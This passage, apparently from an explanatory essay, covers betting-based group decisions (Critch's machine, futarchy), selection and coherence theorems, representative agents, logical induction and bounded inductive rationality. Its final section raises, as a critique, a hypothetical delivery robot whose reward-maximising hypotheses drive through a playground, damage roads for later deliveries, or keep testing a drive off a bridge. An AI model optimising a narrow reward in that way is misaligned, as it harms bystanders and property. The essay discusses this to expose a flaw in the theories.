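Demski argues that the machine strictly improves on futarchy. This can be true by the members' own estimates. If Hana and Ivo's votes always counted equally, the robot would split the day, and both would expect less than they do from the bet. They could bet money on the weather separately, but they wouldn't get the whole gain unless the winner could pay the loser for robot time. Hanson's rules don't let people sell their say over the welfare measure. Demski adds that Critch offers the result as a way for a machine to combine objectives, not as a system of government.

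### Influence for people with bad values

The machine gives more influence to accurate forecasters regardless of what they want. If Hana wanted the robot to spend the day poisoning the neighbours' trees, a rainy morning would increase the weight given to that wish just as much. The neighbours have no protection, because their utility isn't in the sum. Somebody with admirable aims and poor forecasts will lose influence over time.

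The imaginary person in the proof treats rain as evidence that Hana's values are the right ones. Critch calls this reading a bit unnatural because it ties facts about the world to claims about what matters. He suggests, though, that it could explain why some people feel that observation can answer moral questions. Hana's weight rises when it rains only because she and Ivo agreed to bet, and the rain is no reason to think that her garden matters more than his.

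The agreement also changes a person's influence on every subject at once. A commenter asked Demski whether influence could instead depend on the topic, so that a good weather forecaster wouldn't gain more say over schools. Demski replied that the theorem doesn't distinguish between subjects, but that a practical version probably should. That would mean giving up some bets that every member expects to benefit from.

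### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

The case for the machine depends on the idea that a group should do whatever all its members prefer. Mongin objects that people sometimes agree only because their reasons conflict, which he calls spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor country that could have a free bridge to a rich, fast-modernising neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The others want to keep that way of life, but they also want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge, because the outsider can rely only on the people's own reasons, and these conflict.

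Gilboa and colleagues make a similar point by comparing two mathematically identical trades. In one, Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas and Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, so they swap fruit. In the other, Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, and they bet a dollar each. Only the bet requires someone to be mistaken, since Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil.

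They want to allow some trades between people who disagree. In another of their examples, an inventor gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and an investor gives it 30%. He puts up $1 million for half the profit because he is more willing to take the risk, and both would still want the deal if he shared her optimism. So a change passes their test if everyone it affects prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. They proved that a pure bet, which moves money between people who faced no risk before, never passes.

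Hana and Ivo's plan fails this test too. Compared with splitting the day, it benefits Hana only if the probability of rain is above 2/3, and Ivo only if it is below 1/3. If the true probability is 1/2, each can expect 15 instead of 20. The robot gave them the plan they both wanted, but at least one of them is wrong about how much it is worth.

But Mongin's bridge might pass the test. If everyone thought that the bridge would change very little, the traditionalists would still want it for the convenience, and the modernisers might too. Mongin asks whether people actually agree for compatible reasons, but passing the test requires only that they could have.

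Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, proved that when members differ in both beliefs and values, a group generally can't follow every unanimous preference and also maximise the expected value of one utility function under one set of beliefs. The exceptions amount to adopting a single member's beliefs or values. Critch's machine follows unanimous preferences but has no single utility function, since it gives more weight to Hana's garden when it rains. A group can avoid spurious unanimity by deferring to unanimous preferences only when members agree about the relevant probabilities, as in a 2004 theorem that Gilboa and colleagues describe. This weaker requirement lets the group average its members' beliefs and utilities separately. With equal weights, such a group would put the chance of rain at 0.55 and have the robot split the day whatever the weather.

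There are replies in defence of betting. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks why society should stop two investors who know that they are trading only because they disagree, if nobody else bears a cost. He also doubts that regulators could tell such trades from hedging. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* proves that only a policy of allowing all trades satisfies three conditions:

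- The regulator doesn't object to a trade between people with identical beliefs.
- If it doesn't object to several unrelated trades of this kind, it doesn't object to all of them together.
- If it doesn't object to two unrelated trades together, it doesn't object to either one alone.

A supporter of the no-betting test could reject the last condition by arguing that a package may deserve approval because of only one of its parts. Blume and Easley, who proved that complete markets select for accurate beliefs, have also questioned whether such markets are desirable. Their paper with Cogley and colleagues, *A case for incomplete markets* (2018), argues that the usual case for free trade is less compelling when people trade because their beliefs differ, and explores the possible benefits of restricting trade.

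Duffie's question is hard to answer if Hana and Ivo's robot affects only the two of them. It is easier to answer for a government, because its decisions also affect children and others who never agreed to the bet.

### When somebody has lost the bet

A member whose weight has fallen to almost nothing may want to leave. In the grid experiment, Desai and colleagues simulated what the losing person expected from the program at each step. When moves always succeeded, the second person's expectations stayed high until the program turned towards the first goal, then fell sharply. They warn that people in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

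Critch and Russell likewise say that such contracts are useful only if people will honour them after the bets are settled. If Hana expected Ivo to switch the robot off whenever it rained, their plan would be worth nothing to her, and she would refuse it. The theorem also leaves out what each member could get without an agreement. A plan that always serves only Hana is Pareto optimal, but Ivo would do better to buy his own robot.

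*Complete Class* acknowledges the system looks harsh, but suggests people wouldn't want to bet away everything they care about. This is partly right, because people's utility functions already limit how much they bet. If Hana and Ivo were dividing grain and had logarithmic utility, Ivo would still get 18% of it after rain. If both were more risk-averse, with marginal utility 1/c², he would get 32%. But if he keeps forecasting worse than Hana, caution only slows his decline, as it did for Gil.

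The essay also suggests that the winners would look after the losers. They would if their own utility functions included the losers' welfare, which the theorem allows but doesn't require.

In the comments, Demski also offers what he calls a libertarian defence, which is that nobody has the right to stop people from betting away their own influence. If the group gave new influence to anyone who ran out, people would have less reason to forecast carefully. But he also notes that someone who gets nothing from the group has no reason to cooperate with it.

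Another referee whose report NIPS published thought that people often prefer a fair plan to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. Hana and Ivo could insist that the robot always spend half the day in each garden. By their own estimates, Hana would lose 7 and Ivo 4. But whatever the true chance of rain, at least one of them would be better off on average than with the bet, and both would be if that chance were between 1/3 and 2/3.

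## Does a market behave like a single rational agent?

Critch's machine makes decisions for several people but has no single utility function. A market also acts for many people, and it is hard to exploit. By the complete class theorem, a decision rule that no other rule dominates has the highest expected payoff under some prior. This suggests that an efficient market might act like one rational trader with its own beliefs and utility function.

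### Selection theorems

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed searching for selection theorems, which identify the kind of agent that a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, competition for profit or the training of a machine-learning system. A complete theorem would describe the form of the agent's goals and beliefs, what information it takes in, what choices it makes, and which parts of the physical system make it up. Most existing theorems assume some of these features and derive the rest.

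Wentworth counts the Kelly result as a selection theorem because it predicts who will end up rich, though it gives nobody a reason to want the highest expected log wealth. He also counts coherence theorems as selection theorems. They show that people waste resources unless they act as if they were maximising expected utility. For example, suppose someone has an apple but prefers bread to an apple, chocolate to bread and an apple to chocolate. She will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps she will have her apple back and be three pennies poorer.

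| Result | Environment | What does the selecting? | Kind of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Repeated independent bets, with winnings reinvested | Growth of wealth | One who maximises expected log wealth |
| Survival index | Complete market with bounded resources | Share of consumption | A patient and accurate one, with any of a wide range of utility functions |
| Coherence theorems | Choices that cost money or another resource | Nothing in the theorem itself | One who maximises expected utility |

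Wentworth expects selection to supply what is missing from the last row, as long as the available strategies are varied enough and the process can find the better ones.

### From dominated to eliminated

A dominated strategy may survive because nobody uses the one that dominates it. Suppose an insect can inherit one of three habits. Habit A yields 4 offspring every year. Habit B yields 1 in dry years and 10 in wet ones, and habit C yields the reverse. An insect that tossed a coin between B and C would have 5.5 offspring on average in either kind of year, so coin-tossing dominates A. But if dry and wet years alternate, insects with habit A multiply by 16 every two years, and those with B or C only by 10. A takes over unless some insects inherit the habit of tossing a coin.

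Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, identified a condition called convex monotonicity that prevents this. If a mixture of strategies earns more than some other strategy, the strategies in the mixture must also grow faster, on average, than that strategy. They proved that this condition is sufficient, and essentially necessary, for a selection process to eliminate every strictly dominated strategy.

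The standard model of natural selection, the replicator dynamic, meets the condition. If xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, Fᵢ is that strategy's payoff and F̄ is the average payoff, xᵢ changes at the rate

xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄)

The log of the ratio between two strategies' shares therefore changes at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. A strategy that always earns less than another dies out. Similarly, the log of the ratio between two Kelly bettors' wealth changes with the difference in their accuracy.

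This depends on a strategy's growth being unaffected by how common it is. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) prove in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* that any deterministic process meeting four mild requirements lets dominated strategies survive in some games. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) explain in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* that such processes favour rare strategies, and show that imitation can also favour them.

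For example, suppose there are two strategies and people sometimes reconsider which one to use. They look at three other people, pick at random from the different strategies they see, and adopt it with a probability proportional to its payoff. A strategy used by 10% of people then gets picked 13.6% of the time. If one strategy always earns 10% less than the other, about 39% of people will still use it in the long run.

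Betting can favour rare types in the same way, which is why the trader who put the probability at 0.3 survived against a more accurate rival when both bet half the Kelly amount.

### Two people with vetoes

A market passes the usual test of coherence because traders can refuse any trade that would leave them worse off by their own judgment. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that a market still has no utility function in general. *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 sequel by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives the example of John and David, who share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one.

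| | Plain cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. If they start with plain cheese and someone offers anchovy and pepperoni one after the other, they end up with whichever was offered first.

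No series of swaps they accept can return them to where they started, because each swap raises both utilities. But no single utility function describes their choices. They never swap anchovy for mushroom or pepperoni, or either of those for anchovy, so a single function would have to give all three the same utility. It would also have to give pepperoni a higher utility than mushroom, because they prefer pepperoni.

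In a market, the distribution of wealth plays the same role as the topping already on the pizza. Traders don't spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between distributions. Even at the same prices, the market's purchases depend on the distribution that its past trades have produced. Wentworth argued more generally that a committee whose members each have a veto can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. He left open whether this holds under uncertainty.

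### When does a group act like one consumer?

Suppose Tess spends 80% of her money on tea and the rest on coffee, while Cole does the reverse. Tea and coffee each cost $1 a packet, and Tess and Cole have $100 between them. If Tess has $75 of it, they buy 65 packets of tea and 35 of coffee. If Cole has $75, they buy 35 of tea and 65 of coffee. Someone who saw only prices and total purchases could not explain the change as the choices of one consumer with fixed tastes.

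W. M. Gorman studied how to rule this out in *Community Preference Fields*, an article in Econometrica (1953). Let Dᵢ(p, yᵢ) be what person i buys at prices p with income yᵢ. The group acts like one consumer with demand D if

D(p, y₁ + y₂ + …) = D₁(p, y₁) + D₂(p, y₂) + …

however the total income is distributed. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) summarise Gorman's answer: this is possible if and only if everyone's Engel curves are straight lines with a common slope. An Engel curve shows how much of a good a person buys at each level of income. Everyone, rich or poor, must therefore spend an extra dollar in the same way. Tess would spend 80 cents of it on tea and Cole only 20, so they fail the test.

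If Tess always had three-quarters of the income, the pair would look like one consumer who spends 65% on tea. Sandomirskiy (2023) studies groups like this, in which each person's spending proportions don't depend on income, and finds the combined consumer by taking a weighted average. Maliar and Maliar (2005) found that a utility function for the whole society sometimes exists even when Gorman's consumer does not, but it then depends on parameters that describe how people differ. Similarly, the weights in Harsanyi's sum depend, in a complete market, on how much each person started with.

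Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, imposed a stronger requirement. Economists often model a whole population as one person whose utility function has the same form as everyone else's, with only a parameter such as risk aversion set to a different value. Let V(x, a) be the utility of consuming x for someone with parameter a, and let λᵢ be the fraction of the population that has parameter aᵢ and consumes xᵢ. The representative person, with parameter ā, must satisfy

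λ₁V(x₁, a₁) + λ₂V(x₂, a₂) + … = V(λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + …, ā)

for every possible allocation. Jackson and Yariv proved that this requires V(x, a) = c·x + h(a), where c is the same for everyone. An extra unit of consumption must always be worth the same, to rich and poor alike, so nobody can be averse to risk. This excludes logarithmic utility and almost every other function that economists use.

The requirement is looser when everyone shares the same outcome, but most of the usual utility functions still don't meet it. Suppose two people each receive the same reward x, and their marginal utilities are 1/x^0.2 and 1/x^0.8, so their relative risk aversion is constant at 0.2 and 0.8. If the group maximises the sum of their utilities, its relative risk aversion falls from 0.76 when x is 0.01 to 0.50 when x is 1 and 0.24 when x is 100.

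None of this proves that a market has no utility function. The pair sharing a reward have one, the sum of their two utilities, though its form differs from both. Jackson and Yariv's condition for private consumption must also hold for wasteful allocations that no market would reach. The case against a single utility function is strongest when wealth moves between people who would spend it differently, as it does between Tess and Cole.

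### The exception of Kelly bettors

A market of Kelly bettors acts like one person. Suppose Ann has $300 and gives an event a probability of 0.6, and Ben has $100 and gives it 0.2. If an outsider offers to trade contracts at $0.40, Ann buys 250 and Ben sells about 83, for a net purchase of about 167. A single trader with $400, logarithmic utility and a belief of 0.5 would buy the same number.

The bets also move wealth by Bayes' rule, so the pair's wealth-weighted belief changes as one Bayesian's would. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the order of results doesn't matter. If traders' beliefs are fixed, 10 successes in 15 rounds always lead to the same distribution of wealth. This distribution is still a hidden state of the market, but it summarizes the evidence.

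The market stops resembling a single rational agent if wealth moves for any reason other than winning or losing bets. If Ann gave Ben $100 before the bet, their weighted belief would fall from 0.50 to 0.40, although neither had learned anything. The resemblance also weakens when people bet more cautiously. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount. The price closely followed a running average of past outcomes in which each round counted 4% less than the one after it, much like the forecast of someone who gradually forgets old evidence.

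### Would traders contract their way to one utility function?

Nate Soares objected that traders would gain by signing contracts that fill the gaps in their joint preferences. He recounts the debate in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). His objection persuaded Wentworth, who set out the argument with Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?*

Suppose John and David have a 20% chance of getting a mushroom pizza and an 80% chance of getting anchovy. They will then receive one offer, either to swap mushroom for anchovy or to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Before they know which pizza they have, they can agree to give up some of their vetoes.

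| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both give them up | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| John gives his up, and David gives his up with probability 1/4 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

David would refuse the second agreement, but both gain from the third. It keeps the chance of anchovy the same and moves all the probability of mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. Once they have drawn the random number, a utility function fits their choices, because they rank both anchovy and pepperoni above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group with gaps like these has a reason to fill them until it acts like a single utility maximiser.

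They acknowledge that the argument assumes John and David agree about which offers are likely. If the two men disagree, there may be no probability that suits them both, although they could bet on the offers. An agreement that included such bets would be less like one fixed utility function and more like Critch's machine, which gives more weight to whoever forecasts better.

The argument also depends on the pair looking ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A reply to the post pointed out that if they could foresee the offers, they wouldn't need a contract. If they had a mushroom pizza and knew they would be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, they could accept both swaps and end up with a pizza they both prefer to mushroom, while still having no preference between anchovy and pepperoni in other situations. If they couldn't foresee the offers, they would never notice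 what they had missed and would feel no pressure to change. The case for completing preferences is therefore stronger when something else shapes the traders' behaviour in advance, such as a designer or natural selection, but then the difference between being dominated and being eliminated matters again.

Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists who deny that markets act like one agent. If those economists are right, a broker could arrange the missing contracts and take a share of the gains. But writing and enforcing those contracts may cost more than the gains are worth, and John must trust David not to use his veto after an unlucky draw.

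### Coherence without money

The argument about circular preferences assumes that people would rather keep their money. Someone who pays to travel from one city to a second, then a third, then back to the first may enjoy travelling. To call her behaviour wasteful, we need a resource that she wants only for what it can get her. In market selection that resource is wealth, which also determines who has influence later. For a bacterium or a brain, we would first have to identify what plays the role of money, which Wentworth considers an unsolved problem. He raises the possibility of building on theorems showing that agents with many different goals would take similar steps to gain power.

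*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post from April 2026, proves a theorem that needs no such resource. A leader must pick a successor without knowing which choice the successor will face. Each option is a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. The theorem has two conditions:

- The leader's choices depend only on the ordered list of lotteries on offer.
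- If one of the candidates would get the same results as the leader in every situation, the leader's choice of successor leads to those results.

A leader who meets both conditions must maximise expected utility, with further utility functions to break ties. The proof shows that for any other leader, there are two succession problems with the same list of lotteries but with the like-minded candidate in a different place in each. The second condition then requires the leader to make two different choices from the same list, which the first condition forbids.

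The second condition is related to selection, since an organisation will not keep behaving the same way if its new leaders choose differently from the old ones. But the first condition excludes most markets by assumption. Tess and Cole choose differently between the same two baskets of tea and coffee depending on which of them has more money, and the list of lotteries doesn't include that information.

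## Can a market inside one reasoner learn to predict and to decide?

A market of separate people may have no single utility function, but a designer can also build a single reasoner as a market. The traders are small programs, and the prices are the reasoner's probabilities or its estimates of what a choice will bring. Two theories develop this idea, one for beliefs and one for decisions.

### Prices for mathematical claims

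Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. By its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any true mathematical claim follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Yet most people don't know whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. They could find out by calculating, without observing anything new about the world.

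*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that gives probabilities to sentences in a formal language and improves them day by day. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day. Meanwhile, a separate program slowly proves theorems.

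The traders are all the strategies that a computer can work out efficiently, meaning that the computing time for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A strategy specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices, and these amounts must vary continuously with the prices.

A traditional test of rational beliefs is that nobody can offer the reasoner a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. That is too strict here, because anyone who knew a single theorem that the reasoner did not could offer such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient trader exploits the market. Each day, they value a trader's holdings in every world consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, by these valuations, its possible losses over all days and all such worlds are limited but its possible gains are not.

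Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" traded at $0.50 forever. A trader that bought one share a day would risk only a limited sum until the proof appeared, and would then gain $0.50 a day without end.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30, and a proof then shows that at least one is true. The shares cost $5 and are now worth at least $10 in every world still possible. A trader can therefore correct inconsistent prices without knowing what the sentences mean, whereas each Kelly bettor in the earlier markets needed a probability for every outcome.

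### Finding prices that nobody can exploit

The algorithm repeats four steps each day:

1. **List the traders.** A computer can list every efficient strategy by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit and ignoring programs that overrun. Only the first n strategies on the list trade on day n.
2. **Cap their budgets.** Each trader has copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm scales down a copy's trades whenever they could cost it more than its budget and past gains, in any world still open.
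3. **Combine the trades.** The copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 1/2^(k+b). With these weights, all the copies together can never lose more than $2.
4. **Set the prices.** The algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trades would gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

Such prices exist because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose each price rises by the number of shares the combined traders want to buy, or falls by the number they want to sell, while staying between 0 and 1. The theorem says that a continuous adjustment of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders either want no shares of a sentence, buy them at $1, or sell them at $0, so they can't profit. For example, if they want 3 × (0.6 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, its price will be about $0.60.

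The daily limits add up to less than $1, so the combined trades never gain more than that. If one copy gained G dollars, the combination would gain at least G/2^(k+b) − 2. Therefore

G < 3 × 2^(k+b)

The third trader's $4 copy can never gain more than $384. Every trader has such a limit, which is all the criterion requires, but the limit doubles with each place down the list. For the 40th trader's $1 copy, the limit is about $6.6 trillion. Similarly, a market of Kelly bettors can fall far behind its best forecaster if she starts with a small share of the wealth.

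The continuity rule allows the reasoner to hold beliefs about itself. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below $0.50. If traders could buy at any price below $0.50 and switch abruptly to selling at $0.50, no price would balance their trades. The rule prevents this by requiring their trades to change continuously with the price. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price converges to $0.50 so closely that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it will fall on.

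### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs work by supposing a fault in the prices and then describing a trader that would exploit it. For example, the price of every sentence converges because, if a price kept moving below $0.40 and back above $0.60 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below $0.40 and sell it above $0.60, gaining at least $0.20 each time.

The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1, and every disproved sentence has a limiting price of 0. If two sentences can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices.

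Besides becoming coherent in the limit, prices can become accurate before the proofs arrive if the claims follow a pattern that an efficient trader can use. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the only way to prove this for a given input is to run it. On day n, the price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows, even if the run won't finish for centuries. When a series of claims has no pattern that an efficient trader could use, the price approaches the frequency with which the claims are true. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches $0.10.

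Calibration is harder to guarantee. If the reasoner prices infinitely many sentences in a series at about $0.80 and the fraction of them that are true settles, it settles at about 80%. But the fraction may never settle. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit determines whether a whole block is true or false. A price of $0.50 is reasonable for each sentence, but at the end of a long true block, nearly all the sentences the reasoner has priced at $0.50 are true.

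None of these results shows how long the reasoner will take, and no general formula could. Suppose a formula gave, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price would be within that margin of $1 if the sentence had a proof. We could then search for a proof while checking whether the price was ever outside a margin after the day given for it. A sentence with no proof has a limiting price below $1, so its price would eventually fail this check. We could therefore always find out whether a sentence is provable, but logicians have shown that no program can do this for every sentence. The algorithm is also extremely slow, since it finds prices by trying one set of them after another, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use.

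### The action that nobody tests

An agent might use such prices to choose actions by comparing its expected utility conditional on each one. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a 2017 post by Scott Garrabrant, shows how this can fail in a very easy problem. Every day the agent takes either $5, which gives it a utility of 0.5, or $10, which gives it a utility of 1. It takes $10 unless the prices imply a higher expected utility for $5. The logical induction criterion does not guarantee that the agent will learn to take $10.

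Suppose the price of utility conditional on taking $10 is 0.30. The agent takes $5, so the market cancels every bet conditional on taking $10. A trader that pushed this price down loses nothing and can push it down again tomorrow. The reasoner may forecast its own behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if it took $10, because it never does. The price conditional on rejecting the bronze bull could stay wrong for the same reason.

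Better conditional probabilities might not remove the problem. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that an agent's expectations about an action's effects should equal its expectations conditional on the action, because otherwise a bookmaker could exploit the difference. If so, conditional prices are the right ones to look at, but a price can still be wrong if the market never tests it. Demski also acknowledges that agents following this advice behave foolishly in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen sketches a different fix, in which an agent learns from what earlier agents did and what traders predicted.

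The agent could also choose at random occasionally, giving every action some chance of being taken, as a public decision market can. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, accept that this would help but don't think rationality should require it. They point out that some agents may have no source of randomness that their surroundings can't predict.

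They also criticise the usual goal for agents that randomise, which is to minimise regret, here the amount by which the best available option would have beaten the agent's result. In their example, a version of Newcomb's problem, the first option pays 0.25 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. Always taking the first option earns 0.75, with a regret of 0.25. Always taking the second earns only 0.25 but has no regret, so an agent that minimised regret would get the worst possible result.

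### Bidding for the next decision

In their own theory, an agent faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. The theory never refers to what the other options would have paid. Programs called hypotheses advise the agent. In every round, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. A rational agent must meet two requirements:

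- **No lasting overestimation.** The average of the agent's estimates minus its rewards must not stay above zero by any fixed margin.
- **A test for every hypothesis that promises more.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must try its recommendations. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those trials fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

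Neither requirement guarantees much by itself. An agent that always estimates zero meets the first, however badly it chooses. Now suppose an agent meets both, one option always gives a reward of 0.6, and a hypothesis recommends that option and promises 0.6. The promise never fails, so the second requirement lets the agent estimate less than 0.6 only finitely many times. The first requirement prevents its estimates from staying above its rewards, so it must receive at least 0.6 on average.

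An auction can meet both requirements. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, and every hypothesis gets a small allowance.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between three routes each morning, and its reward measures how early it arrives. The reward is 0.20 for the motorway, 0.60 for the high street and 0.70 for the canal road. A different hypothesis recommends each route. In the same order, the hypotheses have wealth of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.53 left from earlier rounds. For simplicity, each receives an allowance of 0.05 a round.

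| | Motorway (promises 0.90) | High street (promises 0.60) | Canal road (promises 0.65) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 bids | **0.80** | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Wealth afterwards | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.58 | |
| Round 2 bids | 0.25 | **0.60** | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Wealth afterwards | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.63 | |
| Round 3 bids | 0.30 | 0.60 | **0.63** | 0.70 |
| Wealth afterwards | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.75 | |

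The motorway hypothesis wins once, pays 0.80 for a reward of 0.20 and can no longer afford a winning bid. The high street hypothesis yields exactly the reward it promised, but loses once a better hypothesis has saved enough to outbid it. From round 4, the canal road hypothesis can bid its full 0.65 and makes a profit each time it wins.

The allowance gives every hypothesis further chances. In one version, the hypothesis in place i on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so none is excluded forever, but the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero. If all hypotheses start with nothing, the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, so its average overestimation per round is at most about 0.012 after 1,000 rounds.

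Tests of bad advice also become rare. If the motorway hypothesis is third on the list and has to beat a bid of 0.65, it can fail only three tests in the first million rounds. But a good hypothesis far down the list may wait a very long time for its first test.

Hypotheses have to make promises because the agent might otherwise compare them unfairly. Suppose the agent chooses from a different set of numbers each day and receives the number it picks. One hypothesis always recommends the largest number. Another recommends the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest number if none is above 0.5. If the agent happens to try the first only on days when every number is small, the second will seem better. But the first hypothesis can promise exactly the largest number each day. The agent will always receive that amount when it follows the recommendation, so it can't keep rejecting the hypothesis.

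### What such an agent earns

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the hypotheses can efficiently identify an option with a guaranteed reward in each round, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average guarantee. This solves the problem of the $5 and the $10. The agent tests a hypothesis that recommends $10 and promises a reward of 1, and the reward always matches the promise, so the agent takes $10 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. Unlike a conditional bet in a futarchy, a winning bid here always settles, because the agent takes the action that the winning hypothesis recommends.

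A similar result holds for options that are random, or that look random to an agent with limited computing time. Suppose the agent can take either a sure reward or a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π (0 or 1). If it can't predict the digits, it learns to take the digit when the sure reward is below 0.5 and the sure reward when that is above 0.5.

The theory also covers decisions that refer to the agent itself. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it would take and would then prefer the other, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the two requirements learns to take the 0.5 almost every time, even though the other option would then have paid 1. It also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as a decision market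 would.

The agent needs more computing time than its hypotheses, though the extra factor can grow as slowly as we like. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, it could always predict a reward of 1 for some other option, and the agent would never test that prediction.

When two such agents play a game against each other repeatedly, many outcomes are possible. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other player earns 0. Defecting guarantees at least 0.2, so each agent earns at least that on average. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than 0.2 on average, some pair of agents meets the requirements and comes as close to the pattern as we like. For example, both agents might always cooperate, or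 one might always cooperate while the other defects half the time, in which case the first averages 0.3 and the second 0.8.

Cooperation is surprising here because each agent cares only about its reward in the current round, and agents that minimise regret always end up defecting in this game. But the proof depends on when the agents run their tests. They cooperate in most rounds, but in a small fraction, which they pick together at random, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 then earns only 0.2, although it would have earned 1 in an ordinary round. These tests meet the formal requirement even though the rounds they use are not typical of the game. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, but not that two separately designed agents would achieve it.

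### Selected for what?

| | Logical induction | Bounded inductive rationality |
|---|---|---|
| What does the market select? | Strategies that profit from mistaken prices | Hypotheses that earn the rewards they promise |
| What serves as wealth? | A budget plus gains, valued in every world still open | Allowances and rewards received, minus bids paid |
| What settles a bet? | Proofs | The reward for the action taken |
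| Where does the utility come from? | There is none, because the reasoner only forecasts | Rewards that the theory takes as given |

Logical induction gives coherent probabilities but no reliable way to act on them. The auction leads to good actions, but its estimates need not fit together as probabilities do, and Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether stronger requirements could make them coherent. They also conjecture that an agent that meets their requirements could be built on a logical inductor that makes some choices pseudorandomly.

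Neither design provides a way to find out what is worth wanting. If the delivery robot's reward measures only how early it arrives, a hypothesis that recommends driving through a playground may deliver its promised reward more reliably than any other and take control of the robot. A hypothesis that recommends a safer route can't outbid it for long unless that route also earns more reward.

The theory also counts only the reward for the current decision, so a shortcut that damaged the road for every later delivery could still win the auction. Testing hypotheses can also do harm. If a hypothesis keeps promising a reward of 1 for driving off a bridge, and the agent's estimate stays below 1, the agent has to test the advice repeatedly. In the theory, the agent loses at most one round's reward with each failure, but the first failure might destroy a real robot.
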